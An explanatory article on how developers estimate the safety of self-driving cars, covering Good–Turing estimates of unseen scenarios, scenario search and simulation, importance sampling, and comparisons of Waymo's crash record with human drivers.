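Their estimate uses the categories that have turned up exactly once, often called singletons. If $K_1$ is the number of singletons among $n$ recordings, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the unseen probability is

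$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n}.$$

To see why this works, take one recording out of the collection and treat it as the next observation. It is new if no other recording belongs to its category, in other words if it is a singleton. Doing this with each recording in turn gives $K_1$ surprises in $n$ attempts. In symbols, if category $j$ has probability $p_j$, the average unseen probability after $n$ draws and the average of the estimate are

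$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{M}] = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}.$$

The two differ only in the exponent, because removing one recording leaves $n-1$ others to compare it with. The difference is at most $1/n$.

The invented long tail from earlier provides a check on the Good–Turing estimate. One million miles yield about 1,010,500 encounters, including about 500 with rare kinds. About 452 of the rare kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 452 in 1,010,500, or 0.045%. The true probability that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is also 0.045%, since about 4,500 kinds are still unseen and each occurs once in ten million miles. The developer can calculate the estimate without knowing that 5,000 rare kinds exist or how rare they are.

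The unseen probability is only 0.045% because most encounters in the calculation are with ordinary traffic. At that rate, the car will meet something new about every 2,200 miles. If the developer counts only the rare encounters, about 90% of them will be of a kind that isn't in the data. A published estimate should therefore state what counts as a draw.

Chance also affects the estimate. In this example, the number of singletons could easily be 20 higher or lower. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between $0.608/n$ and $0.617/n$, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 recordings. The unseen probability also varies between collections. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the same estimate to language models' training data, implies that after 10,000 draws the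 unseen probability exceeds its average by more than 1.7 percentage points at most 5% of the time. These guarantees are too loose to support a claim about one encounter in a million.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of the unseen probability has a small relative error for every possible distribution. For example, an estimate based on the number of singletons is zero when there are none, although the true probability may be very small but not zero.

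The estimate also applies to the unseen categories as a group. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that such results don't extend to any single unseen event. A total unseen probability of 1% could belong to one missing category or be spread over a million, and knowing the total doesn't help identify them.

### From unknown to unknown and dangerous

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough for a situation, even though nothing is broken. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes how the standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. Developers must judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small". The standard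 lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities.

Good–Turing estimates the chance of meeting something unknown, whether or not it is dangerous. To get closer to what the standard requires, the developer can count only the singletons in which the system behaved dangerously and divide by the same $n$. If the car mishandled 45 of the 452 singletons in the example, it would meet a new situation and mishandle it about 45 times per million miles, or once every 22,000 miles.

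This works only if the system was not trained on those recordings. If the recordings come from cars with human drivers, someone also has to find out what the system would have done, preferably in closed loop. Once engineers have used the 45 failures to improve the software, the results no longer measure how it handles new situations, so the developer needs fresh recordings to repeat the estimate.

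### Two worlds with the same number of surprises

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the shape of the long tail matters. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two worlds in which a car meets unsafe surprises equally often, but the surprises are far more varied in one than in the other. The version below uses rates 100 times higher than his to keep the mileages manageable.

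In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a surprise every 10,000 miles on average. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. After 10 million miles of testing, a developer in either world will have recorded about 1,000 surprises.

In the first world, each kind has turned up about ten times, and the chance that any particular kind is still missing is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Almost every later surprise will therefore be of a kind already seen. In the second world, the 1,000 surprises belong to about 995 different kinds. The other 99,005 are still missing, so 99% of later surprises will be of a new kind.

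If engineers fix every kind of surprise they have seen, surprises almost stop in the first world. In the second, the average distance between surprises rises from 10,000 miles to 10,100.

The developer can tell which situation applies from the singletons, but not from the surprise rate before the repairs. Because the estimate here counts only surprises, it gives the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind.

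| Miles driven | Surprises recorded | Good–Turing estimate, 100 kinds | Good–Turing estimate, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 3 million | 300 | 5% | 99.7% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 99.0% |

These results are averages. The difference is already clear after one million miles, long before the developer has finished fixing anything, so the calculation could spare the developer years of repairs that barely reduce the risk. In the second world, halving the estimate would take about 690 million miles, or three and a half years at Waymo's current mileage.

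The $3/p$ rule would not have revealed the problem. After 1,000 surprises, a developer in the second world could say, with 95% confidence about any given kind, that an unseen kind accounts for at most 0.3% of surprises. This is correct, because each kind accounts for only 0.001%, but the 99,005 unseen kinds together account for about 99% of surprises.

Real roads probably produce both common and rare kinds of surprise. If half of all surprises came from 50 fairly common kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones, fixing the problems found in the first 10 million miles would double the distance between surprises to about 20,000 miles. After that, progress would nearly stop. Rapid early improvement is therefore weak evidence that further testing will bring the same benefit.

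In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a developer who only drives, finds failures and fixes them may never reach acceptable safety if very rare kinds of failure together make up much of the risk (a heavy tail). *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost more than anyone can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good. More recently, Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the industry is unlikely to solve the problem in the foreseeable future, partly because rare combinations of ordinary things are practically endless.

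That is his judgement, not a measurement, and the 2018 slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A company with a large fleet could supply much better evidence, without releasing its recordings, by publishing how many kinds of surprise it had seen once, twice and three times at several points in its mileage.

Surprises can also remain dangerous after they have been seen. The comparison assumes that every repair works, but Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails, as it did when a school district tried to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. A near-zero probability of meeting an unseen case would not have revealed that failure.

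### Repeated recordings and new places

All these calculations assume that the recordings are independent draws from the same distribution. A fleet's recordings aren't independent if several cars pass the same road closure, or if a program cuts one traffic jam into twenty scenarios.

Such repeats can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. In the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, suppose every surprise lasts long enough that a second car records it too. The developer then has about 2,000 recordings, no singletons and an estimate of zero, although 99% of later surprises will still be new. The developer can correct this by counting events rather than recordings, so that all the cars that pass one closure on one day contribute a single draw.

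Some dependence is harder to remove, because traffic and weather change gradually. Earlier research had found only restrictive conditions under which Good–Turing works for sequences where each observation depends on the one before. *Just Wing It* (2024) develops an estimator for such sequences. Methods for checking scenario collections still commonly assume independence. For instance, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) allows weather to depend on road type within a scenario but treats scenarios as independent of each other.

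The scenarios a car can encounter also vary from place to place. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a developer who collects data only in flat country and so is unlikely to find scenarios typical of mountains. More data from flat country would lower the estimate of what remains unseen without making the cars any better prepared for mountains. A developer should therefore calculate a separate estimate for each city or type of road, and treat a low figure as applying only to the places where the cars have driven.

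Even in one place, construction methods, vehicles and local habits change over the years. Developers can check how much this matters by comparing an old estimate with later recordings. If last year's recordings gave a 2% probability of encountering an unseen category, about 2% of the first few hundred recordings this year should belong to new categories. If 6% do, conditions have changed, the earlier recordings weren't independent, or someone has changed how they assign categories. Anyone who keeps dated records can do this check with little effort, without first settling the theoretical questions.

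### What counts as new

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how fine the categories are. If the only categories are "motorway" and "other road", there will soon be no singletons and the estimate will be zero. If a van 12.0 metres ahead belongs to a different category from one 12.1 metres ahead, nearly every recording is a singleton and the estimate approaches 100%. Schallau and colleagues note that each added independent yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible categories, so the estimate can vary a good deal between these extremes. An estimate based on road features alone can be close to zero while many combinations of roads, weather and road users remain unseen.

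Roßberg and colleagues' finer categories had the advantage of grouping scenarios that were more alike, but the researchers had no reliable way to choose the best number of categories. For safety testing, a sensible aim would be categories in which a system that handles one example will usually handle the others. Which scenarios belong together then depends on the system. Hauer and colleagues describe a lane change into a gap between two cars. One version of the software enters the gap without keeping enough distance, while a more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same recording is a revealing test of the first version but nearly useless for testing the second.

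An assessor who can't settle on one set of categories can ask for the estimate under several. A low estimate is more convincing if it stays low when the categories are made moderately finer.

The estimate also requires a person or program to recognise when a situation belongs to no known category. Many classification methods can't do this. The network used by Roßberg and colleagues assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it would assign a car reversing down the motorway to the most similar ordinary manoeuvre. The method of Hauer and colleagues then fails too, because its stopping rule depends on whether new types have appeared, and such a network can never identify one. The ten categories that de Gelder and colleagues used for highD have a related weakness. Each contains hundreds of scenarios or more, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, although a quarter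 of the recorded time belonged to no category.

Software that looks for new situations may still miss them. Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in cases it wasn't trained on. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A system that doesn't detect a person can't flag them as unusual. This kind of failure is dangerous on the road because a robotaxi has to recognise that a situation is strange before it can request help from remote staff.

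Failing to recognise new kinds of surprise can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that a program in the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise files nine out of ten new kinds under familiar headings. After 10 million miles, it would report about 99 singletons among 1,000 surprises, giving an estimate of 10% when the true figure is 99%. Labelling errors can also make the estimate too high. If they make one ordinary recording in a hundred look unique, the estimate can't fall below about 1%, however much data the developer collects.

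Repeated recordings, broad categories and unrecognised new cases all lower the estimate, and a developer who wants to release a product has little reason to look for them. An auditor should therefore be more suspicious of a very low estimate than of a high one, and should ask how the developer would have recognised a new category.

People can find out by reviewing a random sample of the recordings that the program filed as familiar. By the $3/p$ rule, if they check 300 recordings and find none misfiled, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are misfiled. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, they would have to check 30,000 and likewise find none misfiled. That would take 5,000 to 7,500 hours at the 10 to 15 minutes a scene that Stanford and Nuro's researchers reported for full labelling. Checking an existing label should be quicker, but reviewers would need the original video,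 because if they worked from the car's own detections they would overlook the same people in yellow clothing.

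## Searching for the missing cases

The Good–Turing method estimates how much is missing from a developer's data, but it doesn't identify the missing situations, so a test team has to look for them. The team can start with desk analysis, then search records from real roads, and then use simulation to produce situations that nobody has recorded. Each of these search methods produces false finds, which are cases that look dangerous but could not happen or would not cause the system problems.

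### Hazard analysis and ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them is broken. Its central idea is the *triggering condition*, a feature of a scenario that sets off a dangerous reaction. In one example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position on a bend. It exposes a weakness in the system, which ISO calls a *functional insufficiency*. The weakness may also lie in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign.

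In a hazard analysis, analysts look for such weaknesses and triggers before anyone drives. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which ISO (2021) covered in an annex to its draft of ISO 21448. Analysts list the commands a system can give and ask when each would be dangerous. For a car approaching a freeway closure, braking too late is dangerous, so they ask what could delay the braking. They might list cones knocked over by the wind, a sign hidden behind a lorry, or a closure set up a minute ago. The maker of a hospital robot could ask the same questions about the command "stop", although the standard applies only to road vehicles.

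The analysis also covers what people do with the vehicle. ISO's draft mentions a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view. A team could search driving logs for years without finding such a case.

Hazard analysis can therefore find dangers that have never occurred, but it misses any cause that none of the analysts thinks of, and it doesn't show how often a trigger occurs. Many of the listed triggers will turn out to be harmless because the system copes with them. ISO allows for this by calling a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established, usually by testing it, that it can contribute to dangerous behaviour.

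The draft calls known hazardous scenarios "Area 2" and unknown hazardous scenarios "Area 3". A successful search moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, where engineers can work on it.

### Crash records and fleet logs

ISO's bibliography lists several crash databases, including Britain's STATS19 and the German In-Depth Accident Study. These contain far more real crashes than any test fleet will have. But they mostly show the weaknesses of human drivers, who fall asleep or look at their phones, and rarely the errors an automated system might make, such as mistaking a road sign for a car. When the team replaces the human driver with the automated system in a simulated reconstruction, many of the crashes won't occur. A crash that does occur may be a false find if the original report said only "collision in roadworks" and the team had to guess where the cones stood.

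Incident reports from automated vehicles are more relevant. The report of Waymo's cars entering the Route 101 closure describes a failure that a database of human crashes would probably not contain. However, these reports cover only incidents that someone noticed.

Fleet logs also contain the events that nobody reported. Engineers can search them by what was in the scene, such as a large object in the lane, or by what the car did, such as braking hard or asking remote staff for help. Searching by the car's reactions can turn up hazards that nobody thought to describe, but it will miss any that the car failed to detect. To find those, engineers can run a slower, more accurate detection program over the stored video and look for differences from what the car detected at the time.

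Log searches are especially good for finding more examples of a known case. After a failure at one closure, engineers can search for every recorded closure with a similar layout. The number of results per mile searched gives a minimum estimate of how often the situation occurs. Reviewers watch the recordings to identify false matches, and at Waymo they rejected 70% of what the search rules returned.

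### Road works from dashcam video

A company's logs cover only the places where its cars drive, but drivers with dashcams record many more. *Dash2Sim* turns dashcam videos of road works into scenes for closed-loop testing. Video from a single moving camera isn't enough to determine actual sizes and distances, so the software reconstructs each scene from the video and nearby Google Street View pictures, whose positions are known. It then detects the cones, signs and vehicles, places them in three dimensions, and combines them with a public map in the nuPlan driving simulator.

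The researchers obtained 4,244 scenes from 4,375 videos, covering 17 American cities. They replayed each human driver's path in the simulator to find faulty reconstructions without checking every scene by hand. None of the drivers had caused an incident, so a low score probably meant that the reconstruction or the map was faulty. The 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100 became the closed-loop benchmark.

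This method removes false finds, but it also removes real ones. The score penalises hard braking and near misses, which the researchers acknowledge are the events they most want to study. In the same kind of replay, a set of difficult scenes from nuPlan's own instrumented cars scored 85, below the threshold. The half of the dashcam scenes that passed therefore probably leans towards easier road works.

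They were still hard for the planners, which had trained on ordinary driving. The best, which combines a learned planner with safety rules, scored 57.5, while the purely learned planners scored 17.7 to 32.7. Removing all other traffic raised the best score only to 62.2, so the layout of the road works seems to cause most of the difficulty.

The simulator gives each planner the positions of all objects, so these tests can't show whether a car would fail to see a cone. All the videos were recorded in daytime and good weather. *Dash2Sim* does not establish whether a low score predicts failures on the road.

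### Expert lists and simulated people

Expert annotators can also list rare situations from memory for others to simulate. The simulator in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* could reproduce just over 50 of the roughly 80 listed types, mostly those that depend on behaviour rather than on how the road looks, such as a pedestrian chasing a hat into the road or a courier parking a tricycle and crossing with a package. The list also includes people drying crops on half the roadway, which probably reflects the annotators' experience of driving in China, and annotators in Phoenix would have listed different situations.

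The researchers describe each person's role in words, and a language model chooses the person's next action every two seconds, such as walking in some direction, picking up an object or getting into a vehicle. The simulator rejects impossible actions and turns the rest into smooth movement. The researchers placed these simulated people and vehicles in more than 230 scenes based on real recordings.

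The best of eight planners had an average safety score of 0.774, on a scale where a collision that is the planner's fault scores 0. To save computing time in these collision tests, the researchers recorded the simulated people's movements in advance and replayed them for every planner, so a pedestrian who would have jumped back keeps walking. Some of the collisions might therefore not happen if the simulated people could react, and the team could check this by rerunning those cases with people who do.

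The researchers also checked whether the simulated people behaved as intended. For ten types that a program could check, they did so 88.9% of the time. In the other 11%, a planner may pass or fail a different test from the one labelled. The simulated people accelerated much like pedestrians in real recordings but moved about twice as fast (2.04 versus 0.97 metres per second), perhaps partly because so many of the situations involve running.

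Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can write scenarios with unrealistic object arrangements or impossible conditions, so human review is often necessary. They also recommend checking scenarios against explicit physical rules.

### Varying a scenario and searching for failures

Once the team has a scenario, they can describe it with a few numbers and vary them. For a van cutting in, these might include the gap, the two speeds and the time the van takes to change lanes. Varying the numbers shows where safe behaviour becomes unsafe, but it can't produce a ladder falling off the van unless someone adds the ladder to the model. Some combinations will be impossible, such as a van that swerves faster than its tyres allow, and engineers can identify many of these by comparing them with recordings of real vans.

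Six numbers with ten values each already give a million combinations, most of which will be uneventful.

*Adversarial search* concentrates on dangerous cases. A program controls the surroundings, receives a reward when the system under test fails, and learns what causes the failures. The failures it finds can be trivial. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the program learned to create dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. If the car's operational design domain excludes dense fog, the team has learned little about driving within it, although they should still check whether stopping in the fog was safe.

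*Adaptive stress testing*, which Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in 2018, looks for the most likely way to fail:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{among runs that end in failure.}$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $x_t$ is what the surroundings do next, and $p$ is how likely that is in ordinary traffic. The car will hit a pedestrian who sprints into its side from a standstill, but this has a very low $p$. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at walking pace would rank higher in the search, and is also a more useful find for the engineers.

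The search depends on a reasonable model $p$ of ordinary behaviour. If $p$ makes sprinting pedestrians too likely, the search will keep returning them. It may also return many versions of one failure and miss the others. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) notes that methods which search for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

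A thousand failures found this way don't show that a system is dangerous, because the program was designed to find failures. To estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary use, the team has to correct for how the tests were chosen.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes this correction. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a situation $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests. After $N$ runs, the estimated probability of failure is

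$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose one in a million ordinary runs fails. A team that chooses its runs at random would need 100 million of them to see about 100 failures. If the team makes the failing situations 10,000 times more likely, one run in 100 fails, and 10,000 runs produce about 100 failures. To correct for the change, the team counts each failure as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is $100 \times 0.0001 / 10{,}000$, or one in a million.

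The saving is smaller when the weights are unequal. If 99 of the 100 failures have a weight of 0.0001 and the last has a weight of 0.01, that single run doubles the estimate.

A bigger danger is that the tests never produce some kinds of failure. If half of all failures happen in low sun and the tests contain no low sun, the estimate will be about half the true value, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. The usual protection is a *defensive mixture*, in which the team draws a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs from the risky distribution $s$ and the rest from ordinary use:

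$$q(x) = \alpha\, s(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x).$$

No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, and every kind of failure has some chance of appearing, though that chance can be tiny. With $\alpha = 0.5$, only 5,000 of the 10,000 runs come from ordinary use, and a failure that occurs once in two million ordinary runs will almost certainly not be among them. The estimate is right on average, but most teams running this test would get a figure that is too low.

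### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses importance sampling in continuous traffic. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability learned by a neural network. If human drivers would make that move once in 10,000 such moments and the learned probability is one half, the move's weight is the ratio of the two, 0.0002. If a run contains several such moves, their weights multiply.

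To get around the curse of rarity, Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, where the only aim was to cause crashes, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas the same method made no progress when trained on all the data.

In their basic experiment, Feng and colleagues simulated a car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway and compared ordinary simulated traffic with the trained traffic. The number of crashes in the last row is calculated from their figures.

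| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per million runs | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Crashes | about 37 | about 10,100 |

After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 91,000 runs on average with the trained traffic, and 190 million with ordinary traffic. The researchers also compared types of crash, but ordinary traffic produced only 37 crashes, which are very few to divide among several types.

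A version trained with a different method caused more and more crashes as it learned, yet it underestimated the true crash rate. This can happen when the network mostly produces a few kinds of crash and rarely produces others, so an assessor shouldn't take a large number of failures as evidence of a thorough search.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a simulator supplied virtual traffic around it. The car's steering and braking were real, but its sensors had no other real vehicles to detect.

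Later work has tried to make the method more flexible and the simulated traffic more realistic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the tests to the vehicle being tested, and Liu's group at Michigan has worked on simulated traffic whose statistics match those of real roads. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes guiding the learning with a continuous measure of risk, because crashes are too rare to provide a useful signal on their own.

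### DNV's upper bound

An approval usually needs an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is harder to provide than a best estimate. Dietrich and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and DNV, derived such a limit for importance sampling. As DNV describes it, the method first finds the region where failures are likely, using a statistical model that suggests informative tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe. It then tests that region heavily while including some tests under ordinary conditions (a "defensive mixture"), and calculates the limit from the weighted results.

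With confidence $1-\beta$, the true probability of failure is at most

$$\epsilon = \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the importance-sampling estimate and $\hat{V}$ measures how much the weighted results vary. Well-aimed tests make $\hat{V}$ small. The last term depends only on the number of runs, the confidence level and the mixture, so better aim doesn't reduce it.

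Dietrich and colleagues start from a "candidate safe set", a range of starting conditions from which a simplified model predicts safe behaviour. In their car example, the simplified model assumed that the following car could brake at 8 m/s², but the tests used 3 m/s². The candidate safe set therefore contained failures in a small region near its edge. The estimate from targeted testing settled on the true failure probability, about 0.8%, much faster than the estimate from ordinary random testing.

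The second example was a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the targeted method gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from ordinary testing and a true value of about 1.37%. Few approvals would depend on a difference this small. The learned failure region missed some failures, but the upper limit is still valid because 85% of the runs came from ordinary conditions and could reach failures outside that region.

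Failures that occur about 1% of the time are also much more common than those that matter most for cars. With the drone study's mixture, the last term, which guards against failures that the search overlooked, would alone require about 21 million runs to bring the limit down to one in a million at 99.9% confidence. Ordinary random testing could support the same limit with 6.9 million runs if none of them failed. The method therefore loses its advantage for very rare failures, at least with this formula, though a tighter inequality might restore some of it. The 10,000 runs in the earlier example can give a good estimate, but they are far too few to prove an upper limit of one in a million.

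### What the scenario model leaves out

The main objection to all these estimates is that they cover only situations the scenario model can generate. Suppose that a fraction $u$ of real situations lies outside the model. The true probability of failure is then

$$P = (1-u)\,P_{\text{in}} + u\,P_{\text{out}},$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ is the probability of failure inside the model and $P_{\text{out}}$ the probability outside it. If $P_{\text{in}}$ is one in a million, one situation in 10,000 lies outside the model, and the system fails in 1% of those, the true probability is twice the simulated one. More simulation gives a more precise $P_{\text{in}}$ and no information about the other two numbers.

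This affects Feng and colleagues' claim that their estimates are "unbiased", by which they mean that the estimates agree on average with ordinary simulated traffic. They assume that this traffic represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The simulated car crashed about once every 1.6 million miles, while they put the average American driver at about one crash every 530,000 miles. Yet they also wrote that automated vehicles were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Highways are easier than most roads, which may explain part of the difference, but the simulation probably also left out many causes of real crashes.

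One response is to build the model from better field data. The University of Michigan's simulations use recordings from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023). These sensors record the type, speed and direction of every road user, so the data aren't limited to what happens around a test car. If they record nothing else, the data would still miss a traffic officer's hand signals.

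The team can also estimate $u$ from field data by checking whether the simulator can reproduce recordings that were not used to build it. If it can reproduce all of 30,000 independent recordings, the $3/p$ rule gives 95% confidence that $u$ is below one in 10,000. Someone has to judge what counts as reproducing a recording, though, and a simulator may reproduce the movements of a scene while leaving out the snow.

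Another reply is to check how realistic the simulation is, for instance by comparing simulated speeds and distances with recorded ones. Most such checks rely on ordinary traffic because most of the recorded data come from it. A simulator can match ordinary traffic very well and still poorly reproduce how people behave in the second before a crash.

Checks against real failures would be more convincing. An assessor could withhold some road incidents from the people who build the simulator, then test whether the simulator can represent them, whether the software version involved in each incident also fails in simulation, and whether the search would have found them. Even 20 incidents would be informative, because if the simulator could not represent five of them, the developer would have good reason to distrust a simulated failure rate of one in a million.

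Developers should also publish a list of the situations they had to leave out. In the agent-driven study, about a third of the situation types on the annotators' list were never simulated. A developer in this position could test potholes and small debris on a track, and exclude snow from the claim until it has other evidence about snow.

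## What operation without failure can prove

A developer can also run the system in real operation, without a list of scenarios, and count how often it fails. Situations then arise as often as they naturally occur, including combinations that no analyst would think to list. Proving much this way takes a very long time, though, because the worst failures are rare even among human drivers.

### 275 million miles without a death

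In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the research organisation RAND how far self-driving cars would have to go. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If $R$ is the probability of driving one mile without a death, then $n$ miles without a death show, with confidence $C$, that the cars are at least that reliable, where

$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

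This is the $3/p$ rule again, with a death in place of a new category. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years, and Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Other questions take even longer to answer. The cars would need 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance of showing that they are 20% safer than people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. (The reasoning was not new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points to similar work in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier.)

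In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (October 2023) put the experience in San Francisco at about 5 million miles per company and compared declaring victory to handing out a medal after the first mile of a marathon. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and at its current pace it would have passed 275 million in July. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence arrived after the decision to release.

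Waymo's cars haven't driven 275 million miles without a death, at least on a broad definition. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in January 2025 when a speeding Tesla hit the queue and killed someone in another car, which bumped the Waymo. Each death that counts raises the mileage needed, from 275 million to 435 million with one fatal crash, 578 million with two and 711 million with three. The benchmark would also have to change, because the 1.09 figure is based on deaths on all American roads, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes on city streets.

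*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates like RAND's for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The inaccuracy matters most if the cars are much safer than people. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the formula behind RAND's figure of 11 billion miles gives 177 million. That can't be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact count gives about 580 million miles for an 87% chance of passing the test. Waymo would reach that in early 2028 at its current pace.

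### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are already common enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study published by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers.

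Waymo now applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles on its public data page. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage in the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
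| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

A fleet that averaged nine serious crashes over this distance would have only about a 2% chance of having three or fewer, so chance is a poor explanation for Waymo's three. Waymo does not give a separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. It points to simulations of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can't show whether the software causes kinds of fatal crash that human drivers don't.

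The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report far more minor crashes than people do, so the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

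That judgement probably affects the result only slightly. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar rule to the same reports. The model marked 26.8% as reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

### Koopman's objections and the replies

Koopman (2025) doubts that such figures establish acceptable safety. The first problem that *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists with calculations like RAND's is that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. If Waymo released a new version each week and counted only that version's miles, it would have about 3.8 million miles of evidence for each. Showing that a version causes serious crashes no more often than human drivers do would take 14 million miles without a serious crash, or nearly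 four weeks of driving. Driving the miles that RAND's calculation requires for deaths would take 16 months.

Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Waymo judges each new release separately, before deployment, using its safety framework and safety case. This is a fair answer if updates change little, but the evidence that they change little comes from scenario tests, so the operating record can't replace coverage for a new version.

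Koopman also objects that remote staff help the cars. Waymo answers that this help has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found its remote programme in line with industry practice. This seems a good enough answer for comparing crash rates. But the cars and the remote staff achieved the record together, so it may not hold if each staff member has to look after many more cars.

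A stronger objection is that many driverless cars are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes in federal reports involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, its 82% advantage would shrink to about 72%. This correction is rough because trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route and time of day.

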